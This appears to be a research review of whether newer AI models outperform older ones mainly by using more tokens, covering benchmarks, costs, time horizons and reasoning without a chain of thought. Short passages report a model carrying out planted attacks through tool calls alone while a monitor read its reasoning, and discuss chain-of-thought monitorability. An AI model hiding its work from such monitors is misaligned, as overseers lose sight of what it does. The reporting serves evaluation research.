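| Capture-the-flag | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| TerminalBench | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| FrontierMath | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| HealthBench Hard | −0.07 | 0.07 |

Newer models tended to start succeeding with fewer tokens on every benchmark, but the correlations were modest, between −0.33 and −0.47. On the cybersecurity, command-line and mathematics tasks, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in budget in the middle range, and they were clearly ahead by the largest budget. They also finished ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, but their curves were hardly steeper than those of older models. HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens for all six models, with almost no difference between generations.

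Statement 2 is therefore false for most of these benchmarks, because newer models lead when both generations have the same budget. But much of their lead on the cybersecurity, command-line and mathematics tasks appears only at large budgets, because the older models gained less from the same extra tokens.

### New tasks, fewer tokens or fewer failures

A model can score higher by solving new tasks or by solving familiar ones more often. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its runs solved it. They estimated how reach, reliability on tasks within reach, and output tokens per solution changed with release date. The table converts their estimates into the change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty.

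| Benchmark | Tasks within reach | Output tokens per solution | Success rate on tasks within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | no clear change | +61 points |
| Capture-the-flag | +49 points | −75% | +22 points |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | −33% | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | no clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench Hard | +10 points | −49% | no clear change |
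| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | −19% | +10 points |

On four of the six benchmarks, newer models solved tasks with fewer output tokens. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which may need longer answers, so this comparison could mislead. When McFadyen and colleagues compared only tasks that every model could solve, newer models still used fewer tokens on all four benchmarks. On 27 shared capture-the-flag tasks, for instance, the newest model used about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest. The "just think more" explanation predicts the opposite for tasks that both generations can do.

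The FrontierMath figures are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because they come from 12 public problems, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data.

The gains are also averages, and AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. AISI has not yet published the full analysis. Chance could explain many of these reversals, as it could some of the cases where models solved a task at a lower effort setting but failed it at a higher one.

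### Whether older models catch up

On FrontierMath, scores for Opus 4 and GPT-5 leveled off at smaller budgets than scores for their successors, which generally kept improving as budgets grew. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models tested on The Last Ones, also stopped improving well before 100 million tokens. Statement 3 therefore looks false in this scaffold for the oldest models on both tests.

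Other curves were still rising when testing stopped, at 10 million tokens for all six models on TerminalBench and at 50 million for all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks. However, McFadyen and colleagues called a curve "rising" if it gained at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. At that minimum rate, an older model would need 100,000 times the budget to close a five-point gap, so a rising curve does not mean that the model could catch up in practice.

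Larger token caps would not have helped in many of the failed runs. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of unsolved runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, not because it had run out of tokens. A scaffold that pushed the model towards new approaches might have improved the results. Older models may also lack the training to use such long runs, a limit Tillman describes with his idea of compute extrapolation.

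Splitting the budget is one way to avoid repetition. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs, each a tenth as long, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
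| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

On all five benchmarks, older models gained more from splitting the token budget into short runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A comparison that allows only single long runs therefore favours the newer models. Letting each model use its tokens in the way that works best for it would narrow the gap between older and newer models, but using several runs also requires a way to pick out the successful one.

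The HealthBench gain probably overstates the benefit of ten runs. A language model grades the answers, and its scores differed from those of two stronger graders by a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Choosing the best of ten runs therefore favours those that happened to be graded too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out because they go equally in both directions, but that applies to the average of the runs, not to the best one.

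Feedback also helps some models keep searching. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. Even without feedback, the study counted a run as successful if any submission was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered solve rates on most of the benchmarks.

### Evidence from other comparisons

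In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped published results by release date and token use. Later models scored higher at the same number of tokens. He found no consistent trend in how steeply scores rose with tokens, but later models could generally use more tokens before their scores stopped improving. His curves are weaker evidence about slope than AISI's curves for individual models, because each point is the average score of the ten best models at that level of token use, and those models may differ from point to point.

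He also compared models by training compute. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the group trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many as the roughly 111,000 needed by the group with ten times the training compute. Statement 3 can be true for a modest target and false for a higher one, because each group's curve eventually flattens.

Very long runs still seem to have diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system's solutions kept improving with more tokens across this range. The study measured quality with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points with each tenfold increase in budget, because the best of ten attempts beats a single extra attempt ten times out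 of eleven. The agents' gains per tenfold increase rose to a peak and then declined. An older agent past its peak would therefore need ever larger multiples of its budget to gain the same number of points.

A larger token count may help little. In *AnalogLayoutWorld*, a November 2026 test of circuit design, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. The two models come from different companies, so the result is not evidence about successive generations, but GLM-5.3's lower score was clearly not due to using too few tokens.

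### Cyber time horizons at two budgets

The widening gap also affects estimates of how fast AI is progressing. AISI calculates 80% time horizons on its narrow cyber tasks, using timed expert attempts for over a third of the tasks and expert estimates for the rest.

One recent model's 80% time horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. Around 8% of the tasks were solved only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI found that the trend in the best time horizons among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. For example, if the horizon doubled every five months at the smaller budget, it would double about every three months at the larger one.

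A fixed cap has this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. On AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens that any agent needed rose almost in proportion to the time a person would take. The fit implies that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. Agents therefore hit the cap first on the longest tasks, where newer models also have the most to gain.

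The estimates are least certain for the longest time horizons. AISI estimates that the horizon at the current frontier is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. But only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation.

Some recent models succeed on these long tasks even with the small budget. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. The model whose horizon rose to 4 hours could not do such long tasks reliably even with 20 times as many tokens. This is strong evidence against statements 2 and 3 over that range of budgets.

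On the longer network attacks, by contrast, models need large budgets. The Last Ones, a simulated attack, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, including an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

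### GPT-5.5 at its maximum and at equal tokens

In June 2026 Noam Brown, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, argued that the usual way of reporting scores had hidden a large improvement. He said GPT-5.5 looked only slightly better than GPT-5.4 when each model ran at its maximum, but much better when both used the same number of tokens. *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of a talk by Brown at the machine learning conference ICML, likewise argues that single scores obscure trends in capability and safety, and proposes plotting performance against compute instead.

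The scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) fit the first half of his argument fairly well. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro (58.6% to 57.7%) and on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online (84.4% to 82.7%). Its lead was larger on some other tests, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 (82.7% to 75.1%).

OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 on its three main coding tests, including SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Since GPT-5.5 also scored higher, statement 2 is false for these tests. Limiting GPT-5.4 to the same number of tokens would probably lower its score and widen the gap. How much wider depends on how GPT-5.4's score changes with the number of tokens, which can't be determined from a single score.

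Brown's example seems to conflict with AISI's results. He found a small gap between models at their maximum settings and a large one at equal token counts, while AISI found that gaps grow as budgets rise. Two things could explain this. First, a newer model may use fewer tokens at its maximum setting than its predecessor does, so the budgets there may not be equal. Second, if both models' scores on a benchmark level off near the same value, the newer model can reach that score with far fewer tokens and still finish only slightly ahead. On harder tasks, the older model's score levels off first and the gap keeps growing.

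GPT-5.5 outscored GPT-5.4 by a wider margin on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks than on CyberGym, another cybersecurity test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 52.4% for GPT-5.4 on the AISI tasks. On CyberGym, OpenAI reported 81.8% and 79.0%. The tasks differ as well as the test conditions, so the token budget may not be the cause of the wider margin.

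### MirrorCode's billion-token runs

Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode to let models attempt programming work that would take a person weeks. Most programming tests stop long before a model could finish that much work. In MirrorCode, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. The model can run the original, read its documentation and try example inputs, but its version must match the original's output exactly on hundreds or thousands of tests, many of them hidden.

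Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt, with a higher limit for the largest programs. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. It describes the best versions of gotree as nearly perfect because they passed all but one of 2,001 tests. One run on a much larger task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

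The leading models still performed differently when given large budgets. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led with a solve rate of 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers' estimate that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, mostly by rebuilding simpler programs such as a calendar utility. If that estimate assumes the same budgets, it is evidence that older models could not have matched newer ones just by working longer.

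Training data could explain part of the difference, since the original programs are public and models may have seen their code. Epoch AI found that models succeeded on programs with no sign of memorisation and failed on some with signs of it. Memorisation therefore does not seem to be the main cause of the results, though it may have raised some scores.

### Tokens, money, time or computation

"Equal budgets" can mean several things, and the choice can decide which model scores higher. OpenAI charges twice as much per token for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, but says the two run at the same speed per token. Suppose a newer model likewise costs twice as much per token as an older one and runs at the same speed. Suppose also that each model gains 10 points from a tenfold increase in tokens, and that the newer one leads by 2 points at equal tokens. The scores and dollar amounts below are invented.

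| What both models receive | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 50% | 52% |
| The time needed to write 1 million tokens | 50% | 52% |
| $20, at $10 and $20 per million tokens | 53% | 52% |

At equal cost the older model scores higher, because it can use twice as many tokens, which adds about 3 points. The newer model would score higher at equal cost only if it led by more than about 3 points at equal tokens, which means reaching the same score with less than half as many tokens.

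Counting tokens is the most direct way to test whether a newer model does better only because it uses more thinking tokens, but the result depends on which tokens are counted. AISI's budgets include input as well as thinking and output, so they count an agent's growing history again at every call. Two models with equal budgets may therefore generate very different amounts of text. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so comparisons are less exact between companies than within one model family.

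A buyer usually cares more about money. Anthropic charges about five times as much per token for Mythos as for Opus, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, but Mythos makes up much of the difference by using fewer tokens. Prices also include profit margins and change over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, even counting the extra tokens that reasoning models use. An older model tested at today's price may therefore get a much larger budget than it had at its release. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks* compares the cost with that of human work to separate longer thinking from bigger jobs.

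Equal time limits favour systems that work in parallel, because ten simultaneous runs can use ten times as many tokens as a single run in the same time. Time limits also penalise slow but successful work. MirrorCode's public leaderboard allows seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt, so it would have stopped the 19-day run after seven days, regardless of how many tokens remained.

Raw computation is the most literal measure of test-time compute. A larger model does more computation per token, so when two models use the same number of tokens, some of the larger one's advantage could come from that extra computation. Outsiders can rarely check this, because most leading developers do not publish the size of their models. GPT-5.5's higher price might reflect a larger model or simply what customers will pay.

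Two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, allow a rough check. The larger uses 5.1 billion parameters per token and the smaller 3.6 billion, so the larger does about 1.4 times as much calculation per token. It was also trained with about nine times as much compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget he compared. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, it gained about five times as much per additional token, and adjusting for the extra calculation per token would not remove that difference. However, on tau2-bench, an easier test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens.

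### What a low token budget hides in a safety test

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. A low-budget safety test could miss this increase, which could move the model past a danger threshold without further training.

A serious attacker can afford the larger budget. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. An attacker who needs only one success can also try many times, but repeating short runs can't replace a long one if the task needs more work than a short run allows. In AISI's example, the 5% might be easy tasks that succeed quickly, while the tasks that matter most for safety never succeed at 2 million tokens.

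Developers therefore need to test dangerous abilities at the largest budgets that a likely attacker could afford, and to report how scores change as the budget grows. A score that is still rising at the largest budget tested is only a lower bound on what the model can do. At about $10 per run, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost around $3,550 per model, although longer tests such as MirrorCode cost far more. Evaluators can also track the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI expects this figure to fall as a larger budget allows more successes, then rise as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

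Small budgets are still useful for some purposes. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap for tracking time horizons because the cap makes results comparable from year to year, and because recent models succeed so often without it that their horizons can't be calculated. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release also needs the high-budget result.

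## Whether costs rise because models think more or because tasks are bigger

Models now use far more compute per task than when reasoning models first appeared, but they also finish longer tasks, which need more tokens. Ryan Greenblatt separated the effect of extra thinking from that of larger tasks in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026). A model's cost may rise relative to what a person would cost for the same task, or it may rise only in proportion to the size of the task. Only the first supports the claim that developers are getting gains from extra thinking.

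### Cost against task length

Greenblatt plots time horizon against cost, with both axes logarithmic. Human work forms a straight line, because someone paid by the hour costs twice as much for a task that takes twice as long. He expects a model to start on a roughly parallel line, with its cost staying at about the same fraction of a person's as tasks get longer. The model's line bends beyond some task length, and each further gain in horizon then takes a larger multiple of compute. He suggests that for work that is easy to check, eight times the compute might then only double the horizon. A better model gets the same results a little more cheaply, and its line stays straight up to longer tasks.

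Greenblatt's charts use invented data, so the picture they show is a hypothesis. He suspects it fits most of the progress made in 2025. One likely exception is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where he thinks some of the key advances let models make good use of much more compute relative to human cost.

The models and prices in the next table are also invented. A person costs $100 an hour. The older model completes one-hour tasks half the time and costs $2 per attempt. The newer model costs $16 per attempt on tasks at its own 50% time horizon.

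| | Older model | Newer model, if tasks are bigger | Newer model, if it thinks more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 1 hour | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Model's cost per attempt | $2 | $16 | $16 |
| Human cost of the task | $100 | $800 | $200 |
| Model's cost as a share of human cost | 2% | 2% | 8% |

The total cost rises eightfold either way. If the tasks are bigger, developers can repeat the step indefinitely and the model will still cost 2% as much as a person. If the model thinks more, each step quadruples its cost relative to a person's, from 2% to 8%, then 32%, then 128%, so after three steps it costs more than a person.

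### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

Two months before Greenblatt's post, Ord found signs in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that models were becoming more expensive relative to people. He divided the cost of a task at a model's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon. By this measure, a model that costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours costs $10 an hour, no matter how fast the model works.

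Ord took his data from a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which shows the time horizon each agent reached at each level of spending. He marked two points on each curve. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost is lowest. The horizon grows faster than the cost up to that point and more slowly after it. The "saturation point" is where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%, a threshold that Ord admits is somewhat arbitrary.

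At the task lengths where they were cheapest per hour, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Hourly costs were much higher on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the total cost per task rose from about $10 to $240, or 24 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, the task length at which it failed half the time.

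Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that unsustainable growth in test-time compute was partly driving METR's trend. He also cautioned that the chart covered only a few models and that he had not plotted hourly cost against release date. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1, so their true costs might be several times lower. This matters a good deal because those were the expensive models. Grok 4, released in 2025, had the same lowest hourly cost as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024.

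### Why METR's curves do not show the cheapest way to work

METR drew curves of this kind to check whether its agents had enough tokens, not to measure how cheaply they could work. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR explains that each model gets a constant token budget and that a run still unfinished at a given point on the chart counts as a failure there. If an agent has a working solution after $3 but spends another $5 checking it before submitting, the chart shows a failure at every budget below $8. Some curves also jump at the end because agents submit their work when reminded that their tokens are running out.

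An agent that knew from the start that it had only $3 might have skipped the checking. As METR pointed out in its July 2026 note on metrics, cutting one long run short is equivalent to running the agent separately at each budget only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how much budget it expects to have left. METR recommends that evaluators ideally tell both agents and people their budget in advance.

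Total spending is also a poor guide. When Ord asked METR for its costs, METR explained that it runs each model until performance stops improving, and sometimes far longer. Token use also depends on software. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used more tokens per action because of a limitation in the interface METR used to run it, and METR warns that comparing absolute token use between models can mislead.

In the comments on Greenblatt's post, Ord observed that the early stretch of these curves looked even better than Greenblatt had assumed, with some horizons growing as roughly the fifth power of spending. He had expected a model with more RL to beat its predecessor at every budget, but most of OpenAI's curves crossed. For example, o1 did better than o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets. Greenblatt replied that runs cut off early probably understate what a model could do if it were trying to stay within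 a small budget, and Ord accepted the point. Greenblatt agreed that there might be a cleaner way to draw his distinction.

### What individual runs cost

Ord's hourly figures have another flaw, which would remain even if agents knew their budgets. The dollar amounts on the chart are caps that apply to every task, while the time horizon is fitted to results on tasks of many lengths. To raise the fitted horizon to two hours, a model usually has to succeed on some tasks of four hours or more, and the cap must be high enough to pay for them. Dividing that cap by two hours makes the two-hour tasks look far more expensive than they were.

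A later reanalysis of METR's data estimated the cost of each run from the tokens it used. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but its fitted horizon reached that range only when the cap exceeded $10. For recent leading models, successful runs near the 50% horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and this share had not risen from one generation to the next. The reanalysis also counted runs as failures if they cost more than a set fraction of the human price. With a limit of either a quarter or a thirty-second of that price, the best horizons still doubled about every three months, almost as fast as with no limit.

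These estimates rest mainly on successful runs, which may be cheaper than failed runs at any given length. Including failures raised the estimated costs of o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed those of most other models little. Models could still be cheaper than people even if failures cost much more than successes. If each failure cost ten times as much as a success, a model that succeeds half the time would cost 33% of the human price per success (3% for the success and 30% for the accompanying failure). This assumes that telling successes from failures costs little.

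METR's tests with larger token budgets also suggest that extra tokens did not drive the trend in software. In February 2026 METR raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens per task, using Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code. The time horizon barely changed in a preliminary measurement. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also had 32 million tokens, but improved only modestly after the first 5 million.

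This fits a pattern that *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) describes, in which an agent can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. On a chart like Greenblatt's, this pattern would appear as curves that bend sharply while the model is still cheaper than a person.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, some of the gain probably did come from more thinking relative to the size of the task. In AISI's example, a model's 80% time horizon rose sixfold, from 40 minutes to 4 hours, while its token cap rose twentyfold. The model was therefore allowed about 3.3 times as many tokens per hour of human work, though the caps may exaggerate this increase, as they do in Ord's figures.

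### Spending up to $10,000 on one problem

METR (2026) also measured how much six models could improve through spending alone on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. The models started from a record of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026. According to The Decoder, each run had a spending limit of $10,000. METR estimated that human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, though it considers this figure very uncertain.

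GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR summarises each result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent. The estimates ranged from $0 to about $3,300. At the highest estimate, the agent's speedup would be a little over 1%.

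This is evidence against statements 2 and 3 for these models, because the older ones made no measurable progress despite large budgets. But the evidence comes from a single problem, and METR doesn't know whether the developers had trained their models on it. Running experiments also accounted for around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so only part of the budgets went to thinking.

### Costs in late 2026

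Prices per token have continued to fall. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the new models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than the previous versions. But a task would cost the same as before if the new model used 25% more tokens to complete it. Customers can also pay double for faster output, which raises the bill without more thinking.

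In MirrorCode, from earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree for $251. An engineer might need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same, which would cost between $9,600 and $81,600 at $120 an hour and 40 hours a week. The model's cost was therefore roughly 0.3% to 2.6% of the human cost. This is one successful run on one program, but it suggests that the model's cost need not be a larger share of the human cost on week-long tasks than on the hour-long tasks in METR's data.

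Such shares are getting harder to calculate for frontier models. METR (2026) puts the error in its time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for models like Opus 4.5, because its test suite is running out of tasks hard enough for them. An hourly cost based on such a horizon is at least as uncertain. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

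The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain part of the shape of METR's cost curves. Even if a model's ability improved steadily with spending, its time horizon would climb quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

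### What would separate the two explanations

The cost data are evidence against statement 2 for software tasks, at least if it means that newer models succeed by thinking more about tasks of the same size. They don't refute it completely, because newer models still use more tokens in total on their longer tasks. In the invented example, the newer model reaches eight-hour tasks by spending $16. If the older model would stall at two-hour tasks with the same $16, most of the gain comes from the newer model itself. But if the older model would also have reached eight-hour tasks, and nobody had let it run that long, the extra tokens would explain the entire gain even though the cost share stayed at 2%. This second case is unlikely for the models METR tested, because METR's curves are nearly flat at the end. AISI's equal-budget comparisons also suggest it is unlikely.

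A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested checking whether costs are doubling faster than time horizons. This would work if METR's totals were the lowest costs at which each model reaches its horizon, but they aren't. Evaluators could get better data by running several generations of models on the same tasks in the same scaffold, with separate runs at each budget and agents that know their limit. They would need to record the cost of every run, including the failures, and what a person would charge for the same result. They would also need to give the older models the newer ones' budgets on the longest tasks, where a constant cost share is least informative about what the older models could have done.

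## What models can do without written reasoning

If two models must both answer immediately, neither can gain from a chain of thought, so any difference between their scores must have another cause. Tests that forbid written reasoning therefore give direct evidence about statement 2, that most of the gap between two models comes from the newer one using more tokens, but not about statement 3, which is about what an older model could do with a much larger budget.

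There was some reason to expect reasoning models to do badly on such tests. Hagendorff (2025), who built an early benchmark of the inferences models make between one token and the next, argued that RL teaches models to avoid large internal steps and spread their reasoning over many tokens. If that were the main change between generations, newer models would think longer but be no better at answering without written reasoning.

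### How the tests work

To test a model without written reasoning, testers ask questions with short answers, such as a number or a letter, and try to make the model write the answer first. The model then has a single pass through its layers to work out the answer, which in theory limits it to fairly shallow calculations. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes one such test of the model OpenAI released in September 2026. The prompt told Astra that it was in "immediate-recall mode", forbade it to plan or check, and asked for the final answer as the first token.

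Anyone who has a model's weights can prevent written reasoning, for instance by stopping the model after one token. With a closed model, the tester depends on the settings the developer offers. The Astra testers ran the older GPT-5.5 with its reasoning effort set to "none". They ran Astra at "low" and relied on the prompt to prevent reasoning. The prompt worked, and in one set of 71,000 samples Astra used no hidden reasoning tokens. GPT-5.5 did not get the same prompt, so the comparison may favour Astra slightly, though the testers doubt that this matters.

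Other models sometimes reason despite the instructions. draganover had to deal with this in Claude models in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a compilation of evidence on the forum LessWrong. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, draganover excluded any Claude model that reasoned on more than 10% of samples and marked the remaining samples with reasoning as wrong. Marking these samples wrong makes the scores slightly too low. For example, a model that reasons on 8% of samples and gets 60% of the others right scores about 55%.

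### "Non-thinking" models that write thousands of tokens

A model can also reason at length in a mode that its developer calls non-thinking. Marie (2026), in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, examined "Instruct" models, which developers market as the quick and cheap alternative to reasoning models. During 2025, some of them began to do surprisingly well on AIME and GPQA Diamond. For example, a small Qwen3 Instruct model scored nearly 30 points higher than the first version of Qwen3 with thinking switched off. Given an AIME-style question, it wrote thousands of tokens of partial attempts, hesitations and questions to itself before it answered.

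Someone comparing only the labels would credit those 30 points to better training, since neither model was supposed to be thinking. Claude 3.7's visible reasoning with thinking off caused the same problem on a smaller scale. Marie tested several Instruct models on AIME questions under different token caps and found that many of the models depended on a sizeable reasoning budget, whose size varied widely between models. He recommends reporting the number of tokens with the score.

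Agents can also work without a chain of thought by doing more of the work through their actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model was told to attack a planted target and knew that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Some of its successful attacks at the highest effort settings contained no thinking tokens, only tool calls. But each call and its result became input for the next step, so the model did not do the work in one pass. Tests that require an immediate answer rule out this use of intermediate text.

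### Time horizons without a chain of thought

In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt applied METR's time horizon method to models solving fairly easy mathematics problems without written reasoning (Greenblatt 2025, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*). Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every nine months.

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5, with thinking on, to estimate how long the median AIME participant would need for each problem, rather than timing people. The 3.5-minute horizon is therefore less certain than the growth rate. If every estimate were twice as long as it should be, the true horizon would be under two minutes, but the doubling time would not change.

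Astra's results were far above this trend. AISI measured horizons on competition mathematics for OpenAI's system card and got 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. At one doubling every nine months, an increase of that size would take more than two years. AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be too high because some of the problems may have been in its training data.

The Astra testers used a broader suite, with 37 sets of questions on subjects from science to chess, and their estimate is much less exact. Astra scored at least 98% on ten sets, which left too few failures to determine the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On the 31 sets with short answers, the usual calculation gave 2.5 hours, with an upper limit far beyond any task in the suite. When the testers added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that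 Astra would fail them all, the estimate dropped to 19 minutes. When they instead removed the sets on which Astra's results hardly varied, it dropped to 9 minutes.

The testers themselves think the horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. A reader objected that nothing in the data justified the imaginary failures. The testers replied that Astra already fails many short puzzles, so it would surely fail very long ones, but they agreed that the lack of long tasks is a big limitation. The result still surprised them, because they had predicted from data up to April 2026 that horizons without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

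Astra's 80% time horizon on the same suite is only about one and a half minutes, so it is also much less dependable than a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes might suggest.

The accuracy figures do not depend on how anyone calculates a horizon. The table shows some of them.

| Questions answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 1% | 55% |
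| Following a chain of linked entries | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| Competitive programming | 54% | 79% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Writing shell commands | 88% | 87% |

Astra's accuracy averaged 19.5 points higher than GPT-5.5's across the 37 sets and was at least as high on 33 of them. Neither model wrote a chain of thought, so thinking tokens cannot explain the difference, although programming answers are many tokens long, which gives a model some room to work as it writes. The largest gains came mostly on tasks where each step depends on the one before. For example, Astra could follow ten links in a row without an error. But the gain on sudoku, which also requires many dependent steps, was only 6 points.

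### The link to pretraining

OpenAI attributes much of this improvement to pretraining. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's models became much smarter as pretraining improved, even without putting any reasoning into words.

The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) compared models' abilities without a chain of thought to the log-perplexity of their base models, which is their average error in predicting unseen text. Models whose base models had a lower error reasoned better without writing. Some changes in architecture also helped. The study reports a different effect for RL, which can give models more control over what they write in their chains of thought.

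It makes sense that the two abilities would improve together. Books and web pages often state a result without the working behind it, and a model that predicts the result correctly has in effect answered a question without writing out its reasoning. But base models with lower log-perplexity also tend to be larger and more recent, so the correlation alone doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

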